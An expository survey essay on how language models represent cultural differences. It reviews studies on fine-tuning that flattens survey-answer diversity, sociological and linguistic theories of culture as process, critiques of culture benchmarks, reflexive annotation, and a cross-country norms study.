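Training can also make a model match people's survey answers more often while erasing the differences between them. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, tuned six models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on World Values Survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries. Each model then answered 31 questions as other respondents, whom the prompts described by country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status.

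They measured alignment by how closely the model's answer matched that of the person it was imitating. On questions with ordered options, a close answer earned partial credit. They measured diversity by comparing the model's answers for people from different countries in the same way, then subtracting the result from 100 per cent. A diversity of zero means the model gives everybody the same answers.

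Training improved alignment by 1.7 to 11.9 points across the six models, but it reduced diversity in all of them. Diversity fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 to between 0.5 and 10.6, compared with 37.9 for the survey's human respondents. People gave an average of 3.61 different answers to a question, while the tuned models gave between 1.06 and 1.71.

Both changes can happen together. Suppose 80 per cent of people in one country and 50 per cent in another would answer yes to a question. If a model answers yes at those rates but can't predict which individuals would, its answer matches a person's 68 per cent of the time in the first country and 50 per cent in the second, or 59 per cent on average. A model that always says yes matches 80 per cent and 50 per cent of the time, or 65 per cent on average. The second model gets the better alignment score even though it erases the difference between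 the countries.

However, the tuned models didn't always settle on the most common answer. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8 per cent of respondents chose "Trust somewhat", but nearly all the tuned models answered "Do not trust very much" every time. Zhang, Xu and Zhang suggest that this answer is a safe middle position, close to most of the others. But by their own measure "Trust somewhat" would have matched people better, because an answer given by more than half of respondents is also the median.

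The loss can also reduce accuracy for particular people. For one Nigerian profile, alignment fell in every model family, in one case from 51.5 to 37.6. Leaving the United States and Australia out of the training data didn't prevent the flattening.

Zhang, Xu and Zhang's proposed explanation is that fine-tuning squeezes cultural information into a narrow part of the network. In most of their tests, fewer than a tenth of the internal units that were most active before training were still among the most active afterwards. They present this explanation as an interpretation, not as proof of the cause. The way a model selects its answers could also reduce variety. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 60 per cent and always outputs its most likely answer will output "yes" every time, even though it gives other answers a combined probability of 40 per cent.

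The human figure of 37.9 is also a demanding standard for cultural differences, because it comes from comparing individuals in different countries and so includes disagreements that would exist between people in the same country. A model that perfectly captured every country's typical answer would still score lower on diversity than people do. A score near zero means a model has failed to capture cultural differences, but a score of 20 might not.

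The six models learned from example answers. Zhang, Xu and Zhang didn't test preference training, which could flatten differences more or less than training on example answers does. PLURAL gives some reason for concern, because the models it tuned separately for each country lost most of the variation between countries.

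## What changes if culture is treated as a process?

Most projects that compare preferences across cultures sort annotators into groups, then look for differences between the groups. On the process account, people make and remake cultural differences as they interact. Researchers should therefore begin with a situation, such as a family deciding who will look after a parent, and find out which differences matter there.

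### Repertoires and particular lives

The sociologist Ann Swidler set out an influential version of this view in *Culture in Action* (1986). She proposed that people have a repertoire, or "tool kit", of habits, skills, stories and symbols, and favour courses of action for which it already equips them. She rejected the idea that culture works by giving people values, which they then pursue. She pointed out that poor young Americans often want much the same things as middle-class ones, including steady jobs and stable marriages, but behave differently, which would not be expected if values determined behaviour.

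A repertoire can contain contradictory things. Someone with a job offer abroad and an ill mother may have grown up with stories about children who gave up everything for their parents and stories about children who left and made the family proud. Knowing which stories a person has heard isn't enough to predict which one they will act on.

Swidler could also explain why some cultures look like sets of fixed traits. In settled times, people's habits suit their circumstances so well that their values and actions seem to form a whole. In unsettled times, such as a revolution, people argue openly about how to live. Swidler would therefore expect national averages to stay stable from one value survey to the next wherever circumstances change slowly. That stability is among the best evidence for the group-trait account, but it is consistent with hers too.

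The anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod made a more political objection in "Writing Against Culture" (1991), arguing that talk of "cultures" makes groups look more uniform, coherent and timeless than they are, and helps to keep "them" apart from "us". She proposed writing about particular people. For example, an anthropologist can describe how one man and his three wives live with polygyny, instead of just reporting that their society practises it. Such a description still records the practice, but also includes the people who disagree about it. Abu-Lughod also drew attention to people whose parentage or upbringing spans two societies, many of whom Re3Culture's recruitment rules probably exclude.

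### Five principles

The linguists Mary Bucholtz and Kira Hall combined ideas of this kind in *Identity and Interaction* (2005), and Zhou and colleagues base their argument on that paper. Bucholtz and Hall's five principles concern identity, which they define as "the social positioning of self and other".

| Principle | What it claims | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | people produce identities in interaction | A man orders coffee in hesitant Welsh. If the waiter answers in Welsh, he is a fellow speaker; if the waiter switches to English, he is a visitor. |
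| Positionality | identities exist at several levels, from broad demographics to momentary roles | At a wedding, one woman is British Asian, a cousin of the bride and the guest who keeps complaining about the music. |
| Indexicality | words, clothes and gestures acquire social meanings | A suit at a beach party suggests that its wearer has come straight from work. |
| Relationality | identities get their meaning from other identities | A woman calls herself Scottish in London and Glaswegian in Edinburgh. |
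| Partialness | every account of an identity is incomplete | A man chooses his tie, has never thought about his accent and can't control what strangers conclude from either. |

Relationality includes disputes over whether an identity is genuine, as well as similarity and difference. Zhou and colleagues take an example from Norma Mendoza-Denton's research on Latina high-school students. Lupe asks in Spanish what Patricia, a member of a rival gang, is looking at. Patricia tells Lupe not to speak Spanish to her, saying that Lupe's isn't good enough. Lupe has used the language to claim that she is Mexican, and Patricia disputes the claim. In arguing, both girls reinforce the idea that Spanish is the test of being Mexican. A dataset that listed both girls as "Hispanic" would not record this dispute.

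Sociolinguists came to this view in stages. Many early studies compared speech across broad categories such as class and gender, which critics considered too coarse. A second wave of researchers did fieldwork to find categories that mattered locally, but still treated each person's category as fixed. A third wave studies how people use language and other signs to present themselves as particular kinds of people. Zhou and colleagues think that research on language technology relies on nationality and now faces the criticism that prompted the second wave, that its categories are too coarse.

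### "Pop" and "soda"

A sign indexes a social meaning when people connect the two. Many people in the American Midwest call a soft drink "pop", while many Americans elsewhere call it "soda". If a stranger asks for pop, you have some evidence of where she comes from, whether or not she realises it. Linguists call this a first-order index.

The evidence is only probabilistic. Suppose Midwesterners make up 20 per cent of the population, and 60 per cent of them say "pop", compared with 10 per cent of other people. A stranger who says "pop" then has a 60 per cent chance of being a Midwesterner.

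Once people notice that Midwesterners say "pop," they can use the word deliberately. An actor can say it to sound Midwestern, and someone who has moved from Minnesota to New York can drop it to fit in or keep using it out of loyalty. Used this way, the word is a higher-order index. The association has itself become part of American culture, familiar even to people who have never been to the Midwest.

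Higher-order associations can outlast the facts behind them. Zhou and colleagues give the example of Pittsburgh, where the image of the unpretentious, sports-loving local comes from the city's industrial working class, although many residents now work in health care or higher education. The same sign can mean different things depending on the audience. Elaine Chun studied Asian American high-school students who sometimes put on a "foreign" way of speaking. A student could use it to help her immigrant parents understand her, or to mock somebody at school.

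### Does writing about groups teach only stereotypes?

Zhou and colleagues use this theory to explain problems they found in their survey of 57 papers. In 40 per cent of the papers, the researchers acknowledged covering only a few cultures. In 37 per cent, they criticised their own cultural proxy as too limited or too coarse, and in 12 per cent they noted that their data were static although culture changes. These figures count only the faults that researchers admitted, so some of the other 88 per cent of papers may also have used static data.

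Another 14 per cent raised the worry that they had recorded stereotypes as cultural knowledge. Some projects search social media for remarks about cultural differences and turn them into entries of the form "in group G, people believe X". Zhou and colleagues argue that such projects "can only learn stereotypes", using the linguist William Labov's definition of a stereotype as a form of speech that people talk about. A post about culture shock in Japan shows what its writer noticed, but habits that nobody remarks on never enter the dataset.

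The distortion could be large. Suppose that in some country 95 per cent of households eat dinner together and 10 per cent own a ceremonial sword. If visitors write about one in a hundred of the households that own a sword and one in ten thousand of those that eat together, posts about swords will outnumber posts about family dinners by more than ten to one.

The claim is right about that kind of project, but its scope is limited. A stereotype in Labov's sense can be true, such as "Midwesterners say pop," and Zhou and colleagues accept that such datasets can be useful. Their argument also applies only to statements *about* groups. A researcher who counts how often people in Minnesota and New York write "pop" learns about usage directly, without reading any remarks about dialect.

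Insiders' statements fall somewhere in between. When Re3Culture's participants wrote principles for how people in their culture should behave, they were describing a group, as a tourist would, but with far more knowledge of it. The accuracy of such descriptions needs to be measured. They may not exaggerate cultural differences, since Eriksson and colleagues found that language models, which learn largely from text, underestimate how much everyday norms differ between societies.

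The question put to annotators affects what preference data records. Annotators who pick the reply they like are acting on their own preferences, whereas those who pick the reply most typical of their country, as PLURAL's evaluators did, are describing a group.

### Aiming for localisation

Zhou and colleagues think that culturally competent systems are a long way off and suggest that much current work should aim for localisation, which means adapting a particular product to a particular audience. Software companies did this long before machine translation worked well, by translating a program's menus and messages into the languages they had chosen to support.

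A developer who localises a system has to say what it is for and who will use it. Users of a recipe app may want no adaptation beyond local substitutes for ingredients. A health-care chatbot could stigmatise patients by guessing their beliefs from their background, so asking them may be better. Patients' medical literacy may also matter more than their nationality. Users don't always want a system to imitate them. Speakers of a regional dialect, for example, may want a program to understand the dialect but not to reply in it.

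Localisation still requires categories. A website that offers "Spanish" has usually settled on one variety, for reasons that are both practical and political. Zhou and colleagues argue that developers should make such choices openly. Their proposal is also harder to apply to a general chatbot, because the same person may ask it about soup and about a dying parent on the same evening. Its developers would have to localise for one kind of request at a time.

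### Who speaks for a culture, and when does it matter?

Three other papers make related criticisms, mostly of the tests developers use to assess models. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) sorts benchmarks by whether they treat culture as knowledge, preference, bias or "dynamics", the last of which is close to the process account. It finds that most prominent benchmarks treat culture as knowledge or preference.

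They also check the 21 benchmarks in their table for six faults. Sixteen benchmarks treat a few annotators as representatives of a whole group, while only six equate nations with cultures. Replacing nationality with a finer category would therefore leave the more common fault in place. They argue that a Muslim annotator supplies a personal relationship to Islam rather than the Muslim view. They recommend letting annotators tell stories and record dissent, and keeping a map of the questions on which a community disagrees.

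The counts are only a rough guide. AlKhamissi and colleagues picked the benchmarks by hand, and they criticise some in the text for faults not marked in the table. One entry, COCO-LM, is a method for training language models, not a cultural benchmark.

In *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, Mwesigwa (2025) proposes that researchers start with the question "when is culture?" instead of "what is culture?" For preference data, this means finding the prompts on which people's backgrounds change their choices. Saakyan and colleagues tried to do this by searching for culturally sensitive items, although they relied on fixed groups of countries.

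Mwesigwa also borrows an argument from the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, who held that people from different cultures could not communicate if they had nothing in common. They share, among other things, the ability to reason and some concern for others. A researcher then has to work out how what people share relates to what is particular to each culture. People in most places would agree that an ill mother needs care, but they may differ on who should provide it and whether paying a nurse counts.

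The title refers to softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. Mwesigwa uses it as a metaphor for how models favour common expressions over rare ones. Rare expressions disappear when developers always take the most likely output, or when training has already lowered their probability, not because of the function itself.

Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, are more concerned with models' replies. They start from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's comparison of a twitch and a wink, which are the same eyelid movement with very different meanings. A "thick" description explains which one it was and what it meant to the people present. Orlowski and colleagues want models to produce "thick outputs", which reflect such meanings. They set three conditions for cultural alignment: the model must represent a suitably limited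 cultural context, be able to express nuance, and respond to the cues in the user's prompt.

Orlowski and colleagues conclude that only a single interaction can be culturally aligned, not a model as a whole, and that general benchmarks are therefore inadequate. The conclusion about benchmarks doesn't quite follow. Whether a diagnosis is correct also depends on the individual patient, yet a hospital can still estimate how often its doctors are right. Similarly, a developer could sample real conversations, ask the users or people like them to judge the replies, and report how often the replies succeed in each kind of situation. Orlowski and colleagues favour collecting such evidence but don't report any experiment that does so.

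### The two accounts side by side

| | Group-trait account | Process account |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of study | a group, usually a country | a situation and the people in it |
| Disagreement within a group | variation around the group's average | a sign of what people are still negotiating |
| Change | a shift in the average between surveys | something people do whenever they enforce, bend or drop a custom |
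| Data required | the same questions put to large samples | detailed situations, choices, reasons and sometimes interviews |
| Cost | low per answer | high per answer |
| Typical error | applying the average to an individual | taking what a few people said for something general |

The accounts can lead to different interpretations of the same data, as in the case of the user with a job offer abroad and an ill mother. Suppose annotators in two countries compare reply X, which advises staying, with reply Y, which advises going. In country A, 60 per cent choose X, and in country B, 40 per cent do.

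According to the group-trait account, people in country A value family duty more. A developer might therefore train a separate reward model for each country. Users in A would then be more likely to be advised to stay, even though two-fifths of A's annotators preferred the other advice.

On the process account, the developer would first ask what the annotators had in mind. The prompt doesn't mention whether anybody else could look after the mother, so they had to imagine it. These invented figures would produce the same result:

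| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Choose X if a sibling lives nearby | 30% | 30% |
| Choose X if nobody else can help | 80% | 80% |
| Imagine that nobody else can help | 60% | 20% |
| **Choose X overall** | **60%** | **40%** |

Here people in both countries agree about what to do in each situation. They differ in which situation they take to be normal, perhaps because country B has larger families or better public care. That difference may well be cultural, but it isn't a difference in how much people value duty. A model trained on the overall figures would give poor advice to a user in A whose three sisters live next door to their mother.

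If the process reading is right, the gap in this example should disappear when the developer adds "I have no brothers or sisters, and nobody else can help" to the prompt. If the gap stays at 20 points however much detail the developer adds, the group-trait reading becomes more plausible. Without a test like this, the process reading risks fitting any result, since its supporters can call any regularity a custom that people keep up and any exception a custom that they are renegotiating.

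The accounts also suggest different replies. A developer who follows the process account might train the model to ask who else could help and what the mother is most afraid of. Interviews might produce options that were in neither X nor Y, such as taking the mother abroad or asking an aunt to speak to her. But open questions aren't necessarily culturally neutral. Always asking "what do *you* want?" treats the decision as one person's. The anthropologist in The Jakarta Post made much the same complaint about ChatGPT's advice on a family dispute.

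A chatbot also can't use every part of a human repertoire. A friend could build trust by saying that she once left her own mother. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an AI-generated podcast in which one host mentions old films that "your grandma might watch" and the other host agrees that they feel different. Between two people, this exchange would draw on experience and create rapport. A language model has no grandmother and no experience of going to the cinema, so a listener who knows that it wrote the script will take the remark differently.

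### Asking annotators where their judgments come from

*Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) tested "reflexive annotating", a way to collect the reasons that ordinary annotation leaves out. Thirty people recruited through Prolific first described their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two short advertisements, one for a secretary and one for beauty products. Afterwards they highlighted the passages that had influenced them, attached labels such as "class" or "native language", and explained the connection. Five also gave hour-long interviews.

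The labels that mattered changed from text to text, and sometimes from sentence to sentence. Participants also reasoned from experiences they hadn't had. One man had never faced discrimination in hiring but said he could easily imagine how it would feel. A table of demographics would not show which labels mattered for each passage or which experiences participants had only imagined.

Reflection changed some participants' judgments. One woman first called the job advertisement "very fair", and ordinary annotation would have kept only that answer. She then noticed that the advertisement's requirement for native English speakers would exclude bilingual people who speak English perfectly.

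The explanations weren't always easy to use. One participant highlighted the word "exclusive" in the beauty advertisement without saying whether she approved of it. Another criticised the same text mainly for excluding poorer people but filed the comment under gender. Some wrote almost nothing, which Arzberger and colleagues interpret as a choice not to put in more effort or emotion. Others found it painful to recall discrimination or awkward to acknowledge privilege, and one was uneasy about sharing personal details until she felt sure they would stay private.

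The study had no comparison group, so some of the changes of mind could have come from reading the text twice. The task may also have created some of the links it recorded. People who have just described their gender are likely to mention gender when they then read a sexist advertisement. This fits the process account, because filling in a form is also an interaction in which identities emerge. But a developer who wants to know what influences ordinary annotators can't assume they had the same identities in mind.

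The experiment was about fairness, and most participants were White or Black English speakers, so its value for comparing cultures is untested. Arzberger and colleagues excluded two people whose non-English answers they couldn't reliably interpret. A project on cultural variation would need staff who can interpret answers in the participants' languages.

Qadri and colleagues applied Geertz's idea to images in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025). In workshops in South Asia, they studied how participants interpreted AI-generated images of their own cultures. A thin evaluation might check whether a picture of a wedding shows the right clothes. Participants also discussed the meanings they attached to what they saw. Qadri and colleagues propose that communities help define the measures researchers use to judge such images.

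The format of a question can affect the result even without workshops or interviews. In *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, Bagheri Nezhad (2026) reviews over 50 papers, including one in which Kabir and colleagues found that open-ended and multiple-choice questions can lead to different conclusions about a model. An open-ended answer can express uncertainty or give a reasonable alternative that the test's designers hadn't listed.

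### Following custom or pleasing yourself

People can know a custom and not want to follow it. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, separated the two by asking 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about everyday dilemmas. In a typical dilemma from their wider collection, someone at a dinner in India can either wait for the host to begin or start eating while the food is hot. For each of seven dilemmas, participants chose both what they would do and what they thought most people there would consider appropriate.

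The table shows how often participants chose personal preference over custom. The individualism scores are Hofstede-style, and a higher score means a more individualist country.

| Country | Individualism score | What I would do | What is appropriate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 38 | 42.1% | 30.0% | +12.1 |
| India | 48 | 23.9% | 18.6% | +5.3 |
| South Africa | 65 | 33.9% | 41.1% | −7.2 |
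| United Kingdom | 89 | 23.9% | 21.8% | +2.1 |
| United States | 91 | 22.9% | 26.8% | −3.9 |

Americans put their own preferences first about half as often as Brazilians. They should have done so more often if individualism were a trait that guided behaviour across situations. Across the five countries, the correlation between the individualism score and the share choosing personal preference for themselves is −0.69, when such a trait should produce a positive correlation. Five countries are too few to establish a trend, and many of the dilemmas took place abroad, where a polite visitor from any country may follow local custom.

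Some of the differences between the two questions are also small. If each country supplied 40 people, each percentage is based on about 280 answers, and the differences have a standard error of roughly four points. In that case, only Brazil's difference is clearly larger than chance would produce. The number of answers is uncertain, because 200 people answering two questions about seven dilemmas would give 2,800 judgments, while Borah and colleagues report 4,098.

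They also report that the country where a dilemma took place was the strongest predictor of whether people followed custom. Removing the dilemma's country from their regression for personal choices worsened the fit by 67.4 units of deviance, a measure of how badly a model fits, compared with 18.5 for the participant's own country. But the dilemmas took place in many countries, and the reported significance levels imply that the regression used 16 coefficients for the dilemma's country and three for the participant's. Per coefficient, the participant's country explained slightly more, at 6.2 units against 4.2. Both mattered, but the analysis doesn't show that the situation matters more than the person's background.

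Removing age and gender from the regression changed the fit by exactly 0.00, probably because another term still in the regression contained the same information. The apparent finding that age and gender made no difference is therefore doubtful.

Participants agreed with each other least about dilemmas set in their own country. This fits Zhou and colleagues' argument, since people may have a simpler picture of other places than of home. Another possible explanation is that the survey told participants the local custom, and someone who knows nothing else about Ukraine has little reason to choose differently. In either case, a developer who asks outsiders about a country's customs may find more agreement than exists among the people who live there.

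Models had trouble identifying the dilemmas that divided people. Borah and colleagues prompted six models, five of them small, to answer as people of different nationalities, ages and genders. They checked whether each model's answers varied more on the dilemmas where people's answers varied more. The best correlation, for GPT-5.4-mini, was only 0.24. A model could match the majority's choice on most dilemmas even if its answers didn't show which ones were contested.

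In a separate test, larger models' answers depended on who wanted to depart from custom. The models allowed it in 1.9 per cent of cases if only the person acting wanted to, 8.7 per cent if only the other person did, and 26.2 per cent if both did. A country's average can't represent these differences, because the country is the same in all three cases. The human study didn't vary who wanted to depart from custom, so it can't show whether people would draw the same distinctions.

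### What the process account makes harder

Developers can train a reward model even if culture keeps changing, though engineers may object that they would have nothing to train it on. The model scores a reply together with its prompt, so it can already score X higher for an only child and Y higher for someone with three sisters nearby, as long as the prompts contain those details. Zhou and colleagues concede that the lack of a single truth will trouble people who want to build general systems. Developers also have to collect new data when customs change, which is expensive.

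Comparing results across countries is a more serious difficulty. If researchers in India and Brazil each use the categories that matter locally, they can't put their results in one table. A value survey can compare 90 countries because everyone gets the same questions, although the comparison misleads if people understand those questions differently. Researchers could compromise by giving every annotator a common set of prompts plus some local ones, but some of their most informative results would then apply to only one place.

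The studies are small because the work is slow. In Arzberger and colleagues' study, participants spent 32 minutes on average, made two judgments each and earned £9 an hour, so each judgment cost about £2.40. At the same wage, a one-minute comparison would cost 15 pence. The cost per judgment would fall if each person judged more texts, because some of the 32 minutes went on introductory exercises.

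Whether a small sample is a problem depends on what it is used for. If 5 per cent of a population reasons in a certain way, a random sample of 30 has a 79 per cent chance of including at least one such person, and a sample of five has a 23 per cent chance. Thirty people can therefore reveal most of the common reasons for a judgment, but they are too few to show whether 5 per cent or 15 per cent of the population holds a particular reason.

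The process account could also make disadvantage harder to see. If researchers treat ethnicity as something people negotiate from one conversation to the next, they may stop recording it, and then they can't tell whether a chatbot gives worse answers to Black users. Kirk and colleagues found that panels of white people in PRISM chose models that left non-white participants worse off. They could discover this only because they had asked about ethnicity.

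Developers can record demographic categories without assuming that the people in each one think alike. Employers and landlords can treat people as members of a group regardless of what those people believe, and so can a language model. A developer can therefore use ethnicity to check how a system treats people without using it to guess what they value. Recording these categories still carries a privacy risk, and collecting detailed personal reflections increases it, because a few facts about someone's life can be enough to identify them.

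### Proxies as provisional choices

Process-based studies need proxies too. Borah and colleagues use country as a proxy for culture, and Arzberger and colleagues gave participants 11 identity labels and let them add others. Bagheri Nezhad argues that some approximation is unavoidable, and that a proxy can be useful if researchers treat it as a partial view of a community. The risk is that someone summarizing a test of national values or local food will describe it as a test of culture.

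On this view, a proxy is good if its users state it openly and are prepared to give it up. They could test nationality as a proxy by grouping annotators according to their choices, without looking at nationality, and then checking whether the groups match countries. If they do, nationality is a reasonable shortcut for that kind of prompt. If the groups instead separate people who have cared for a parent from people who haven't, the developer should record that. Zhou and colleagues similarly propose that researchers look for cultural categories in the data instead of imposing them.

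AlKhamissi and colleagues likewise accept that the nation can be useful as "one layer among many". An equation can include several of these layers:

y_ai = μ + C_a + S_i + K_ai + u_a + w_ai

S_i is the effect of the situation the item describes, and K_ai is any further effect of that situation on members of the annotator's group. The other terms keep their earlier meanings, so C_a is still the average effect of belonging to the group. On the group-trait account, C_a should be substantial and stay much the same across sets of situations. On the process account, S_i and K_ai should matter more, and C_a should change with the situations.

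Estimating these terms would require annotators from several groups to judge the same situations, with details such as the presence of a sibling changed one at a time. D3CODE's regional averages can't settle the question, because its comments don't vary in this controlled way.

A project can also combine the methods, using quick choices to find where people disagree and reflections to help explain why. It could collect 100 quick choices on each of 1,000 prompts for £15,000, at 15 pence each. It could then ask 30 people to reflect on each of the 50 prompts that divided annotators most, which would cost £3,600 at £2.40 per judgment. Collecting 30 reflections on each of the 1,000 prompts would cost £72,000.

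The equation still conflicts with the process account in one respect. It fixes the groups and situations before anyone answers, but on the process account people can change both during a conversation. A user who first asks whether a good daughter would leave may decide, three messages later, that a good daughter is one who sends money home. A dataset of single replies would contain her first question but not this change.
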